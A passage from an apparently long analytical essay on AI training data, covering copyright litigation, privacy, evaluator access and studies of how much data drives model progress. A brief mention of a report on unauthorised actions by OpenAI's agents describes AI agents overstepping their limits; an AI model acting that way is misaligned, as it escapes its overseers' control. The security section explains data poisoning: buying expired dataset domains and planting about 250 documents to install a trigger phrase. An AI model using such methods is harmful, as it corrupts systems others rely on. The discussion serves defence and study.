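In June 2025 Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. He compared it to a person reading widely and then writing something new. He stressed that the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, and said the case would have been different if they had. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one. But Anthropic had no right to stock a permanent library with pirated books, even if it used some of them for training, and it faced a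 trial over damages.

The two sides settled in August 2025. The settlement covers 482,460 works, far fewer than the seven million pirated copies, partly because owners had to have registered their copyright in time. Courts can award $750 to $150,000 per work, depending partly on whether the infringement was wilful, so in theory Anthropic could have owed between $362 million and $72 billion. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. According to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*, it also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two pirate libraries.

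A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) ends the owners' claims about past copying of the listed books for training. But the owners can still sue over anything Claude has written and anything Anthropic has done since 25 August 2025.

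The payments will not reach everyone soon. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) estimates a payment of $3,127 for each claimed work, usually split equally between author and publisher, after the judge cut the lawyers' fees. In August, law firms outside the authors' main legal team filed two appeals over fees, and a class member who wants larger payments and the inclusion of unregistered books filed a third. About 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have sued Anthropic themselves.

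After this, a developer's lawyers would have good reason to advise against publishing a list of sources. When Anthropic downloaded the two large pirate libraries, it also downloaded their catalogues, with titles, authors and ISBNs. Such records make it much easier to work out which books a company copied and who owns them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), a post on a blog about AI copyright cases, notes that OpenAI destroyed at least two book datasets it had used for training, Books1 and Books2, which its GPT-3 paper had named but not described. OpenAI said it had deleted them because it no longer used them.

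However, secrecy gives limited protection once a case begins, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. It can even hurt the company. Anthropic gave the authors suing it a spreadsheet showing the composition of its training mixes, then took it back, and Alsup held the resulting gaps in the evidence against Anthropic. He also ruled against Anthropic over how it had acquired the pirated books, not over the training itself, so a developer that buys its books would have less to fear from publishing a list of them.

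Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, wrote in 2025 that copyright lawsuits had not meaningfully changed where companies get their data but had made them far less open about it. If she is right, authors who sue to learn how companies use their work may make it harder for later authors to find out.

### Other copyright cases

Alsup's reasoning does not bind other judges. Two days after his ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided Kadrey v. Meta in the same district. Meta won because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to their sales. But Chhabria thought training without permission would often be illegal, because a model could flood the market with competing books and reduce demand for the originals, a theory lawyers call market dilution. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes that both rulings depended on the evidence before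 each judge.

The first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use went against the developer, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the finding that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright. Ross, a start-up that has since closed, built a legal search tool using material derived from the headnotes of Westlaw, a database owned by Thomson Reuters. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in a court decision.

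The title of Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance, a group of authors that favours broad access to knowledge, criticises the court in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) for protecting the headnotes at all. Under the doctrine of merger, copyright does not cover wording when there are very few ways to express an idea, which may be true of a one-sentence summary of a legal rule.

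The ruling's effect on chatbots is uncertain. Ross used the material to build a direct competitor to Westlaw, whereas a language model produces new text on almost any subject. The judges emphasised that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

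The largest pending case may be the one The New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023. Both sides have asked the judge to decide it without a trial. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At $750 each, that would be $8.1 billion, but US law treats a compilation as a single work, so the court could count far fewer works.

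The US government has filed a brief supporting OpenAI on fair use, and several other briefs argue against the theory of market dilution. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, takes neither side. It thinks training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

According to Williams (2026) in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, US courts had not settled the question by early November. Until they do, even a developer that has never used a pirate library takes a risk by publishing its corpus, because nearly all web text is copyrighted.

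### Contracts and privacy

Some data is not the developer's to release. A news agency that licenses its archive for training will not want anyone to download it for free. A supplier that sells the same practice tasks to several customers would lose its business if one customer published them. The people whose conversations OpenAI and Anthropic train on have not agreed to let strangers read those conversations.

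Removing names doesn't solve the privacy problem. Netflix released film ratings from about half a million subscribers, without their names, for its million-dollar contest. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who knew roughly when a subscriber had rated a handful of films could usually identify that person's whole record. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010 after a privacy lawsuit. Conversations with a chatbot contain much more personal information than film ratings.

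These are good reasons for withholding the text, and most advocates of openness accept them for private conversations, but they are weaker reasons for refusing to describe it. A developer could say how many tokens came from customers' chats and what rules it used to select them without exposing anyone. Some licensing contracts may forbid even this, but the developer negotiated those contracts and could have asked for terms that allowed it.

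### Security

In data poisoning, an attacker plants text or images on the web so that a model trained on them will misbehave. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that a published dataset can make this easier. Some links in image collections such as LAION's point to expired domains. An attacker can buy those domains and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of a 400-million-image dataset, or about 40,000 pictures.

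An attacker may need far fewer examples. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever it read a certain phrase. A model with 13 billion parameters didn't need more poisoned documents than a model with 600 million.

A developer could argue from this result that it should hide its filters, since an attacker who knows them can write text that passes. Secrecy makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker who needs only 250 documents can post thousands of varied pages and expect some to get through. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from searching the corpus for planted text. Carlini and colleagues proposed a remedy that requires more disclosure, in which dataset makers publish a cryptographic fingerprint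 of every file so that users can tell when someone has replaced it.

Secrecy is easier to defend for text that a developer has removed from its training data because the text is dangerous. A list of the documents the developer judged most useful for making a biological weapon would help people who want to make one.

### The dispute over evaluators' reports

The trade-secret concern extends beyond publication on the web. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were arranging for outside evaluators to work inside their offices and assess the risks of their models. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later.

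On October 13, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. The report, which BNN Bloomberg carried as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), relies on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies also worried that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once. Another person told Reuters that judging a model's risk can require information a company regards as crucial intellectual property, which has led to arguments and redactions.

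Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control on October 5, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while it keeps the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

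Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company cannot share with the public. METR will publish its results, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

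The talks covered all kinds of trade secrets, and nobody has reported a specific dispute over a training corpus. But a company that worries about what six vetted visitors might publish is very unlikely to post its corpus online.

### The case for openness

Ai2 publishes its Olmo models with their training data and argues that researchers cannot study a language model scientifically without knowing what it was trained on. When a model answers a hard question, for example, it may have reasoned its way to the answer, or the answer may have been in its training data. Developers can reply that users care mainly about whether a model works, which anyone can test. That reply is reasonable for a company choosing a coding tool, but less so for a scientist who wants to know why the model works.

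Other advocates of openness focus on the people whose work is in the corpus. Writers, programmers and photographers can't object to a use, or ask to be paid for it, if they don't know about it. Many authors first learned that their books were in Books3 from a searchable list that The Atlantic published in 2023. The Anthropic settlement is unusually good evidence that people act on this information. By April 2026, owners had claimed payment for 440,490 of the works on the settlement's list, or 91.3%. Writer Beware cites estimates that fewer than 10% of eligible people usually take part in a class action. The prospect of $3,000 certainly helped, but the owners could not have claimed it without the list.

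EleutherAI's founders began building open models and datasets in 2020 because they did not want knowledge of a powerful technology to belong to a few companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers that scores AI companies on what they disclose, argues that without knowing how companies build their models, legislators will write poor rules and the public cannot hold the companies to account. It compares AI to social media, where companies also became more influential while outsiders knew little about how their products worked.

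A serious objection to publishing training data is that it can spread pirated books, which harms their authors a second time. The Pile, a public corpus that EleutherAI released in 2020, contained Books3, so anyone who downloaded it also got nearly 200,000 pirated books. EleutherAI has since helped assemble the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed.

LAION's experience is evidence for both sides. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed that LAION's collection of five billion image links included more than 1,000 links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the collection and later released a cleaned version, but it could not recall the copies people already had. But outsiders found the images only because the collection was public, and they could not run the same search on a company's closed dataset.

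### Describing the data without releasing it

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has proposed a compromise. Its definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, requires developers to release a model's parameters and training code. They need only describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

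The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires a developer to describe all the training data, including any it cannot share, and to explain where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them. The developer must also list the data that are public or that others can buy, and say where to get them. The Initiative judged that Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia models meet this standard, but Meta's Llama 2 does not.

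The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires developers to describe their training data but not to publish them. This almost completely answers objections based on contracts and privacy, since a hospital or a chatbot company could describe its records without releasing them. The Initiative argues that requiring the data themselves would confine open-source AI to the few fields where all useful data are free to share. But the definition doesn't address developers' concerns about competition or legal risk. It asks for their filtering methods, which are among their most valuable secrets, and for a full account of where the text came from, which is evidence a plaintiff would want.

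Some supporters of free software consider the compromise too weak. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity, objects that people cannot fully study or change a system when its maker withholds the data. This objection is strong when much of the data is withheld. If a model's accounting skill comes from 50,000 private tasks, a careful description of them will not let anyone else build an equivalent model without paying for new tasks. Researchers also cannot use a description to check whether the training data included a particular test question.

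### Confidential access and delayed release

Another proposal is to let a few auditors inspect the data in confidence. OpenAI said in its GPT-4 report that it planned to share more technical details with outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

Outside experts have already inspected a training corpus confidentially, as part of a lawsuit. In 2024 OpenAI let experts working for The New York Times and the Daily News search its training data on computers it controlled. The newspapers' lawyers said the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased some of the results, apparently by accident. The experts could search the corpus without its release, but they depended on OpenAI for the computers, the access and the safekeeping of their work.

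Auditors can check a company's claims, such as that it excluded a benchmark's questions, while protecting trade secrets and private conversations. Suppliers who would never accept publication may accept an inspection. Audits help ordinary researchers and authors much less, since they learn only what the auditor may report. A report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, on unauthorised actions by OpenAI's agents shows these limits. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the evaluators changed the report's emphasis and tone after hearing the company's comments. They said they had marked every omission relevant to their conclusions, but readers cannot verify this.

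A developer could also publish its data after a delay, perhaps when it retires the model. Elon Musk's xAI has done this with the parameters of some older Grok models, but not with their training data. A delay addresses the competition argument well because much training data loses commercial value over time. Old practice tasks become too easy for newer models to learn from, and rivals discover similar filtering methods on their own. Researchers would still get a real frontier corpus to study, though a few years late.

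Delaying publication helps much less with the other objections. A private conversation is still private after five years, and a licence may never allow publication. Delay does not remove the legal risk either. US copyright owners have three years to sue, but most federal appeals courts count from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. A developer that published a list of the books in an old training set might therefore begin the three-year period for owners who had never heard of the copying.

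## How much of the progress comes from data

Researchers without access to the leading companies' training data have estimated its contribution by retraining small models on public data, comparing published scores, and extrapolating. Some conclude that better data accounts for most of the recent gains in efficiency, while others find that computing power explains nearly all progress at the frontier. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies count different things as data.

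### How a compute multiplier works

Most of these studies express their results as compute multipliers, as Hernandez and Brown did for ImageNet. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes an example from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which a company with a multiplier of 2 scores 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million.

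Better data has a multiplier, just as a better network does. Suppose a model needs 8 × 10^18 operations to reach a given score when it trains on raw web text, but only 2 × 10^18 when it trains on filtered text. The filter has a multiplier of 4. If a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) has a multiplier of 2, and the two gains are independent, a developer who uses both needs 10^18 operations, an eighth of the original amount. Because independent multipliers multiply, the credit is easier to divide if the gains are counted in doublings. The filter accounts for two doublings and the optimiser for one, so two thirds of the gain comes from data.

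A multiplier means little without the compute level and the test used to measure it, because some methods help only at large scale. In an invented example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), a network design called a mixture of experts has a multiplier of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25.

### Old and new corpora with old and new recipes

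The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author J. Han published the most direct test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one open model recipe (a network design with its optimiser and training settings) and one public corpus. The 2019 pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, a corpus of about nine billion tokens that volunteers built to imitate GPT-2's. The 2025 pair was Ai2's OLMo 2 recipe and UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web corpus. Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of recipe and corpus, using up to 10^19 FLOPs, so they could change one while holding the other fixed.

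Patel and Han ranked the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. They couldn't rank them by how well they predict text because the corpora differed. All the models split text into tokens in the same way, and Patel and Han chose the model size and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) separately for the different combinations.

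At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus gave a multiplier of 12.0, and changing the recipe gave one of 3.7. That is 3.6 doublings for data and 1.9 for recipes, so data would account for about two thirds of the total gain in doublings.

Patel and Han also concluded that the gains from recipes and corpora are mostly independent. They trained one model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs. Adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and a fixed number for each corpus accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

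Another of Patel and Han's figures fits poorly with the idea that the gains from recipes and data are independent. If they were, the new recipe and the new corpus together should have a multiplier of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. But Patel and Han put the joint gain at a factor of 1.57 per year, which compounds to only about 15 over six years. Their error ranges (one standard deviation either way) do not explain the difference. Even the low ends of the separate yearly gains, 1.19 for recipes and 1.45 for data, together compound to about 26 over six years, while the high end of the joint gain, 1.65, compounds to about 20.

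Together, the two changes therefore amount to about 3.9 doublings, not 5.5, and how much credit each one gets depends on which comes first. In the table, both separate gains are assumed to start from the 2019 baseline.

| Order of the changes | Doublings from the corpus | Doublings from the recipe | Share from data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New corpus first | 3.6 | 0.3 | 92% |
| New recipe first | 2.0 | 1.9 | 52% |
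| Average of the two | 2.8 | 1.1 | 72% |

Data accounts for more of the progress in either order, but the range is wide. The 88% figure is consistent with this because it describes the fit across all 49 combinations, and the newest recipe on the newest corpus is only one of them. Scale may be one cause of the shortfall. A model trained on the 2025 corpus reaches the old score with a twelfth of the compute, and a recipe whose benefit grows with compute would help less at that smaller scale.

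Patel and Han acknowledge several limits to their experiment. Their largest runs used hundreds of millions of times less compute than outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, and small runs can't show the value of recipe changes that made very large runs possible. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large developer would have to repeat dozens of times. They didn't test synthetic or expert-written data, and most of their corpora are different selections from the same source, Common Crawl. They also think their error bars understate the uncertainty about recipes, because they could do only limited tuning of the settings.

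The choice of tests probably favoured some corpora as well. The Pile, which includes patents, court opinions and medical papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such text may help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Newer filters often rely on a classifier that predicts which text will raise a model's performance. Part of the 12-fold gain may therefore come from a closer match between the corpus and the tests.

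There is some evidence that public data also gives large gains in bigger models. In *Physics of Language Models*, an eight-billion-parameter model matches Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with about one fifteenth of the training compute, measured as parameters times tokens. The model combines a new network design with Nvidia's public corpus, Nemotron-CC. The design alone reduces the tokens needed by about 30%, a factor of 1.4, which leaves a factor of about ten for the corpus and any other differences in training. But Llama-3.1-8B is fairly easy to match with less compute, because Meta trained it on far more text than is efficient for a model of its size, and the last trillions of tokens added little.

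Byrnes got a similar number for data with a rougher method. A small open model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests the 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the chips, and 8 from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model.

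### A regression across 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, trained no models at all. They collected scores and training compute for 809 models that developers had released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They then fitted this equation:

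ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* × log₁₀(*c*) + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

Here *y* is a model's score, adjusted for guessing, and *c* is its training compute. *δ* depends on the release period and captures progress that all developers share, *ν* depends on the developer, and *ε* is the remainder for the individual model. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted scores between 0% and 100%. The estimate of *β* is 0.79, so a model with ten times the compute has log-odds 0.79 higher, which would raise a score of 30% to about 49%.

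Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance and the developer's identity explains about 14%. Nearly half remains unexplained. Compute matters much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%.

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
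| --- | --- |
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Differences between the two developers | +0.3 |
| Everything else about the two models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, more than enough by itself to produce the improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the earlier model's performance to compute and 88% of the later one's, which they summarize as scale explaining 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

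Other factors matter more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile turn compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

People sometimes cite this study as evidence against the importance of data, but its method can't separate data from the other causes. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as

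*c* = 6 × parameters × tokens

Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on two trillion tokens, so *c* is about 8.4 × 10^23. If Meta had trained the same network on 20 trillion tokens of similar text, *c* would be ten times higher and the predicted score would rise from 30% to 49%. The entire gain would count as scaling, even though Meta had only added text. Gains from better text count toward the other terms. A filter that everyone adopts adds to *δ*, one that a single company keeps to itself adds to *ν*, and one that a company uses for a single model adds to *ε*.

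The developer term doesn't isolate the effect of data. Mertens and colleagues write that it could reflect fine-tuning methods, high-quality datasets, stronger models used as teachers, and good engineering. Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest advantages, each about 60 times as efficient as small developers. Nvidia has since released most of the data behind its Nemotron 3 models, so a large developer effect doesn't necessarily come from data that a company keeps secret. The coefficients for OpenAI and Anthropic imply multipliers of about 10 and 9, but their standard errors are nearly as large as the coefficients, so the true advantage could be zero.

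OpenAI and other closed developers don't publish their models' parameter and token counts, so Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from one website, LifeArchitect.ai, for the largest proprietary models. They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain. Scale was still the largest source of frontier gains with those models excluded.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed known improvements from a small model one at a time. They trained every model on the same public corpus, C4, so none of the differences they measured came from data.

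Most improvements were small, and their combined effect was smaller than their separate multipliers implied. Multiplying the separate effects of four refinements to the transformer gives 3.55, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined effect of 1.33. For the whole step from the LSTM, an older design, to a modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run even worse than a Model T because the parts don't fit together, so a tester would overestimate how much of the car's progress came from the engine. Patel and Han's figures show the same kind of shortfall for data and recipes.

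The switch from LSTMs to transformers was different because its benefit grew with compute. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. In the experiments, the part of the prediction error that training can remove fell with compute *C* as *C*^−0.067 for LSTMs and *C*^−0.093 for transformers. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, which they take as the compute level of 2023.

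| Change | Multiplier at 2023 compute |
| --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between parameters and text | 3.7 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The first two account for 88% of the total, measured in doublings. The second is partly a finding about data. Until 2022, a widely cited rule was to put most additional compute into larger networks. Researchers at DeepMind then showed that the amount of text should grow in step with the number of parameters. Gundlach and colleagues class this correction as an algorithmic improvement, but applying it meant training on more text.

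Dividing 22,000 by 3,360 leaves a factor of about 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues write that better data selection could explain it, but so could better tokenizers, many small innovations, or errors in their extrapolation. Fogelson later told readers who took the gap as a measurement of data's contribution that the paper doesn't claim data must fill it. The paper's only figure for data, a multiplier of at most about 3, comes from earlier comparisons of web corpora, such as DCLM's. Gundlach and colleagues consider this figure highly uncertain and leave it out of the total. In the latest version, they cite Patel and Han and accept that newer corpora may have a larger effect.

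The remainder is too uncertain to support an estimate. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, so the unexplained factor could be as high as 45, or there could be nothing left to explain. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the 22,000 may be about ten times too high, which would also eliminate the gap.

### Ho's estimate of yearly progress

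Anson Ho, who led the work behind the 22,000 figure, reviewed this research for Epoch AI in 2026. He prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress" because the gains may come largely from data. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He says his answer could change from one day to the next and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

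One of the estimates he reviews comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Benchmarks often become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. Ho and colleagues therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using this formula:

expected score = σ(*α* × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve like the one in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, and *α* sets how quickly scores rise on a particular benchmark. A model gets 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. Researchers can use ability ratings to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and to estimate how much less compute a newer model needed to reach a given ability. The main version of this method gives about sixfold progress per year. That figure combines the effects of better data and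 better algorithms, so researchers can't tell from it which contributed more.

Ho argues mostly from indirect evidence that data contributed a lot. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if training efficiency improved tenfold each year, the later model's training would be about a million times as efficient. He doubts that the visible differences in design can explain such a large gain, and follows Millidge in pointing to better data. He also notes that models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute.

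Ho puts particular weight on synthetic data and distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability while using about 3% of the compute needed to train the teacher, a multiplier of more than 30. But this excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and distillation alone does not take a developer beyond the teacher's level. Ho also points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. He thinks data quality and scale-dependent algorithms were both important, but he isn't sure that either explanation works quantitatively.

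### Adding data quality to a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The usual form treats every token as equally useful. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a term for quality:

*L* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/(*D*^*β* × *Q*^*γ*) + *E*

*L* is the error in predicting text, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens, and *E* the error that would remain with unlimited resources. *Q* is the quality of the corpus, which ranges from just above 0 to 1, the value for clean text. The other values come from training runs.

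Subramanyam and colleagues varied *Q* by taking some of the documents in a set of web text and replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones. If they damaged a quarter of the documents, *Q* was 0.75. They trained small models on up to ten billion tokens in 63 runs and found *β* ≈ 0.396 and *γ* ≈ 0.401.

Because *γ* is well below 1, they conclude that language models tolerate moderate damage well. But the exponents on *D* and *Q* in their formula are almost equal, which suggests that halving the quality raises the error about as much as halving the number of tokens. A developer whose documents are half damaged would need about twice as much text to reach the same error. Based on a second set of experiments, on translation, the developer would need about 1.6 times as much.

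This makes the trade-off between quality and quantity usable, but random damage is a crude substitute for real differences in quality, such as that between a textbook and an advertisement. A single value of *Q* also implies that the corpus with the higher value is better at every scale, which is often false. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 differently filtered or rewritten versions of web text. The choice of corpus changed every constant in the usual formula, including the exponents. The curves for different corpora frequently crossed, so the best corpus for a small budget was often not the best for a large one. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain could therefore be much larger or smaller at frontier scale.

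Ardalani and colleagues also project that removing exact duplicates, which made up 17% of the text, reduces the compute needed by a factor of 100. That is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's finding that wider deduplication barely helped FineWeb. Such multipliers are very sensitive to small mistakes in the fitted curve, because a model's error falls so slowly with compute. If it falls as *C*^−0.1, for example, a corpus that lowers the error by 10% has a multiplier of about 2.9.

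### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it compares | Measure of performance | Contribution of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han | Public corpora and recipes, 2019–2025, up to 10^19 FLOPs | Ten easy tests | 12-fold on its own |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 released models, 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro | Not separated |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Model designs on one corpus, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs | Error in predicting text | At most about 3-fold, from other studies |
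| Ho's review | Published estimates of yearly progress | Mostly benchmarks | Large, but no figure |

Patel and Han study what improved when compute stayed the same, while Mertens and colleagues study a period in which frontier compute grew 5,000-fold, so both can be right. In a rough calculation, that growth equals 12.3 doublings, and the 7.5-fold multiplier from shared progress adds another 2.9. If 72% of the shared progress came from data, the average in Patel and Han's experiment, better data contributed 2.1 of the 15.2 doublings, or 14%. Data would still be the main source of the efficiency gains.

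But a developer with more compute usually also trains on more text. If parameters and tokens each account for half of the growth in compute, the additional text contributes another 6.1 doublings, and data's share rises to 54%. This calculation mixes results from different scales and tests, so neither percentage is a real estimate. It does show that data's share depends heavily on whether "data" means only better text or also more text.

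The choice of test matters nearly as much. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic compared its unpublished recipe with several open-weight models. Its efficiency multiplier over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was 47 on private code but only 15 on mathematical reasoning. Over DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was 48 on code and 127 on mathematics. Nvidia's heavy use of mathematical training data may explain why Nemotron did comparatively well on mathematics. Magic's figures cover its whole recipe, so they don't show how much of the advantage comes from its training data.

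Most of this research also leaves out the rise of large-scale reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, and Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same error in pretraining but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so a study of pretraining alone would find almost no progress between them. Reinforcement learning depends on practice tasks and graders, the kind of data developers now buy and keep private.

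Pretraining has changed since then too. OpenAI recently published the prediction error of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Better corpora, better recipes and more compute could each have contributed, but the error figures alone aren't enough to separate their effects. The four studies in the table mainly cover the slower period.

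### What would show that private data matters

Patel and Han tested only public corpora, so their result shows how much public data had improved by 2025, not that private data drives progress. A university or start-up could have had the whole 12-fold gain without buying any documents. The experiment would have come out the same whether OpenAI's corpus was ten times as good as UltraFineWeb or no better.

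A company with a private corpus could answer this question for pretraining by adding that corpus to Patel and Han's experiment. It would train models with its own recipe and a public one, using each recipe on both its own corpus and the best public corpus, with equal compute. It would have to use tests that nobody had used to tune either corpus, and count the compute used to generate any synthetic text. It could then publish the multipliers without releasing the corpus.

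Such an experiment would cost about $260,000 at DCLM's largest size, with four combinations and three repeats of each. Each run takes about 7,300 hours on one H100 chip, or about $22,000 at $3 per hour. Since the ranking of corpora can change with scale, the company should also repeat the comparison at larger sizes. With 100 times the compute, the same set of runs would cost about $26 million, which is still little compared with what the leading developers spend on training.

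Post-training would need a separate comparison. The company could give two copies of the same pretrained model equal amounts of reinforcement learning, one on public tasks such as those from SWE-rebench and the other on its private tasks. It should then test both on kinds of work that neither set covers, since private accounting tasks will help most with accounting. The company might find that its pretraining corpus is hardly better than the public ones while its private tasks are much better than the public tasks, or the reverse.

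## Whether private data gives a lasting lead

Even if a company ran these experiments and found its private data far better than anything public, the advantage might not last. Rivals can train on its models' answers, buy from the same suppliers, hire its staff or build similar data themselves.

### How a model's answers pass on its training

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher's developer may have paid experts for thousands of tasks and run many attempts at each before the model solved them reliably. The student's developer only has to send the teacher similar questions, keep the good answers, and use them as worked examples.

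The answers alone are enough, without the teacher's parameters or training data. Suppose the teacher gives answer *x* to a question with probability *p*(*x*) and the student gives it with probability *q*(*x*). Training on many of the teacher's answers reduces the student's average error:

average error = −Σ *p*(*x*) × ln *q*(*x*)

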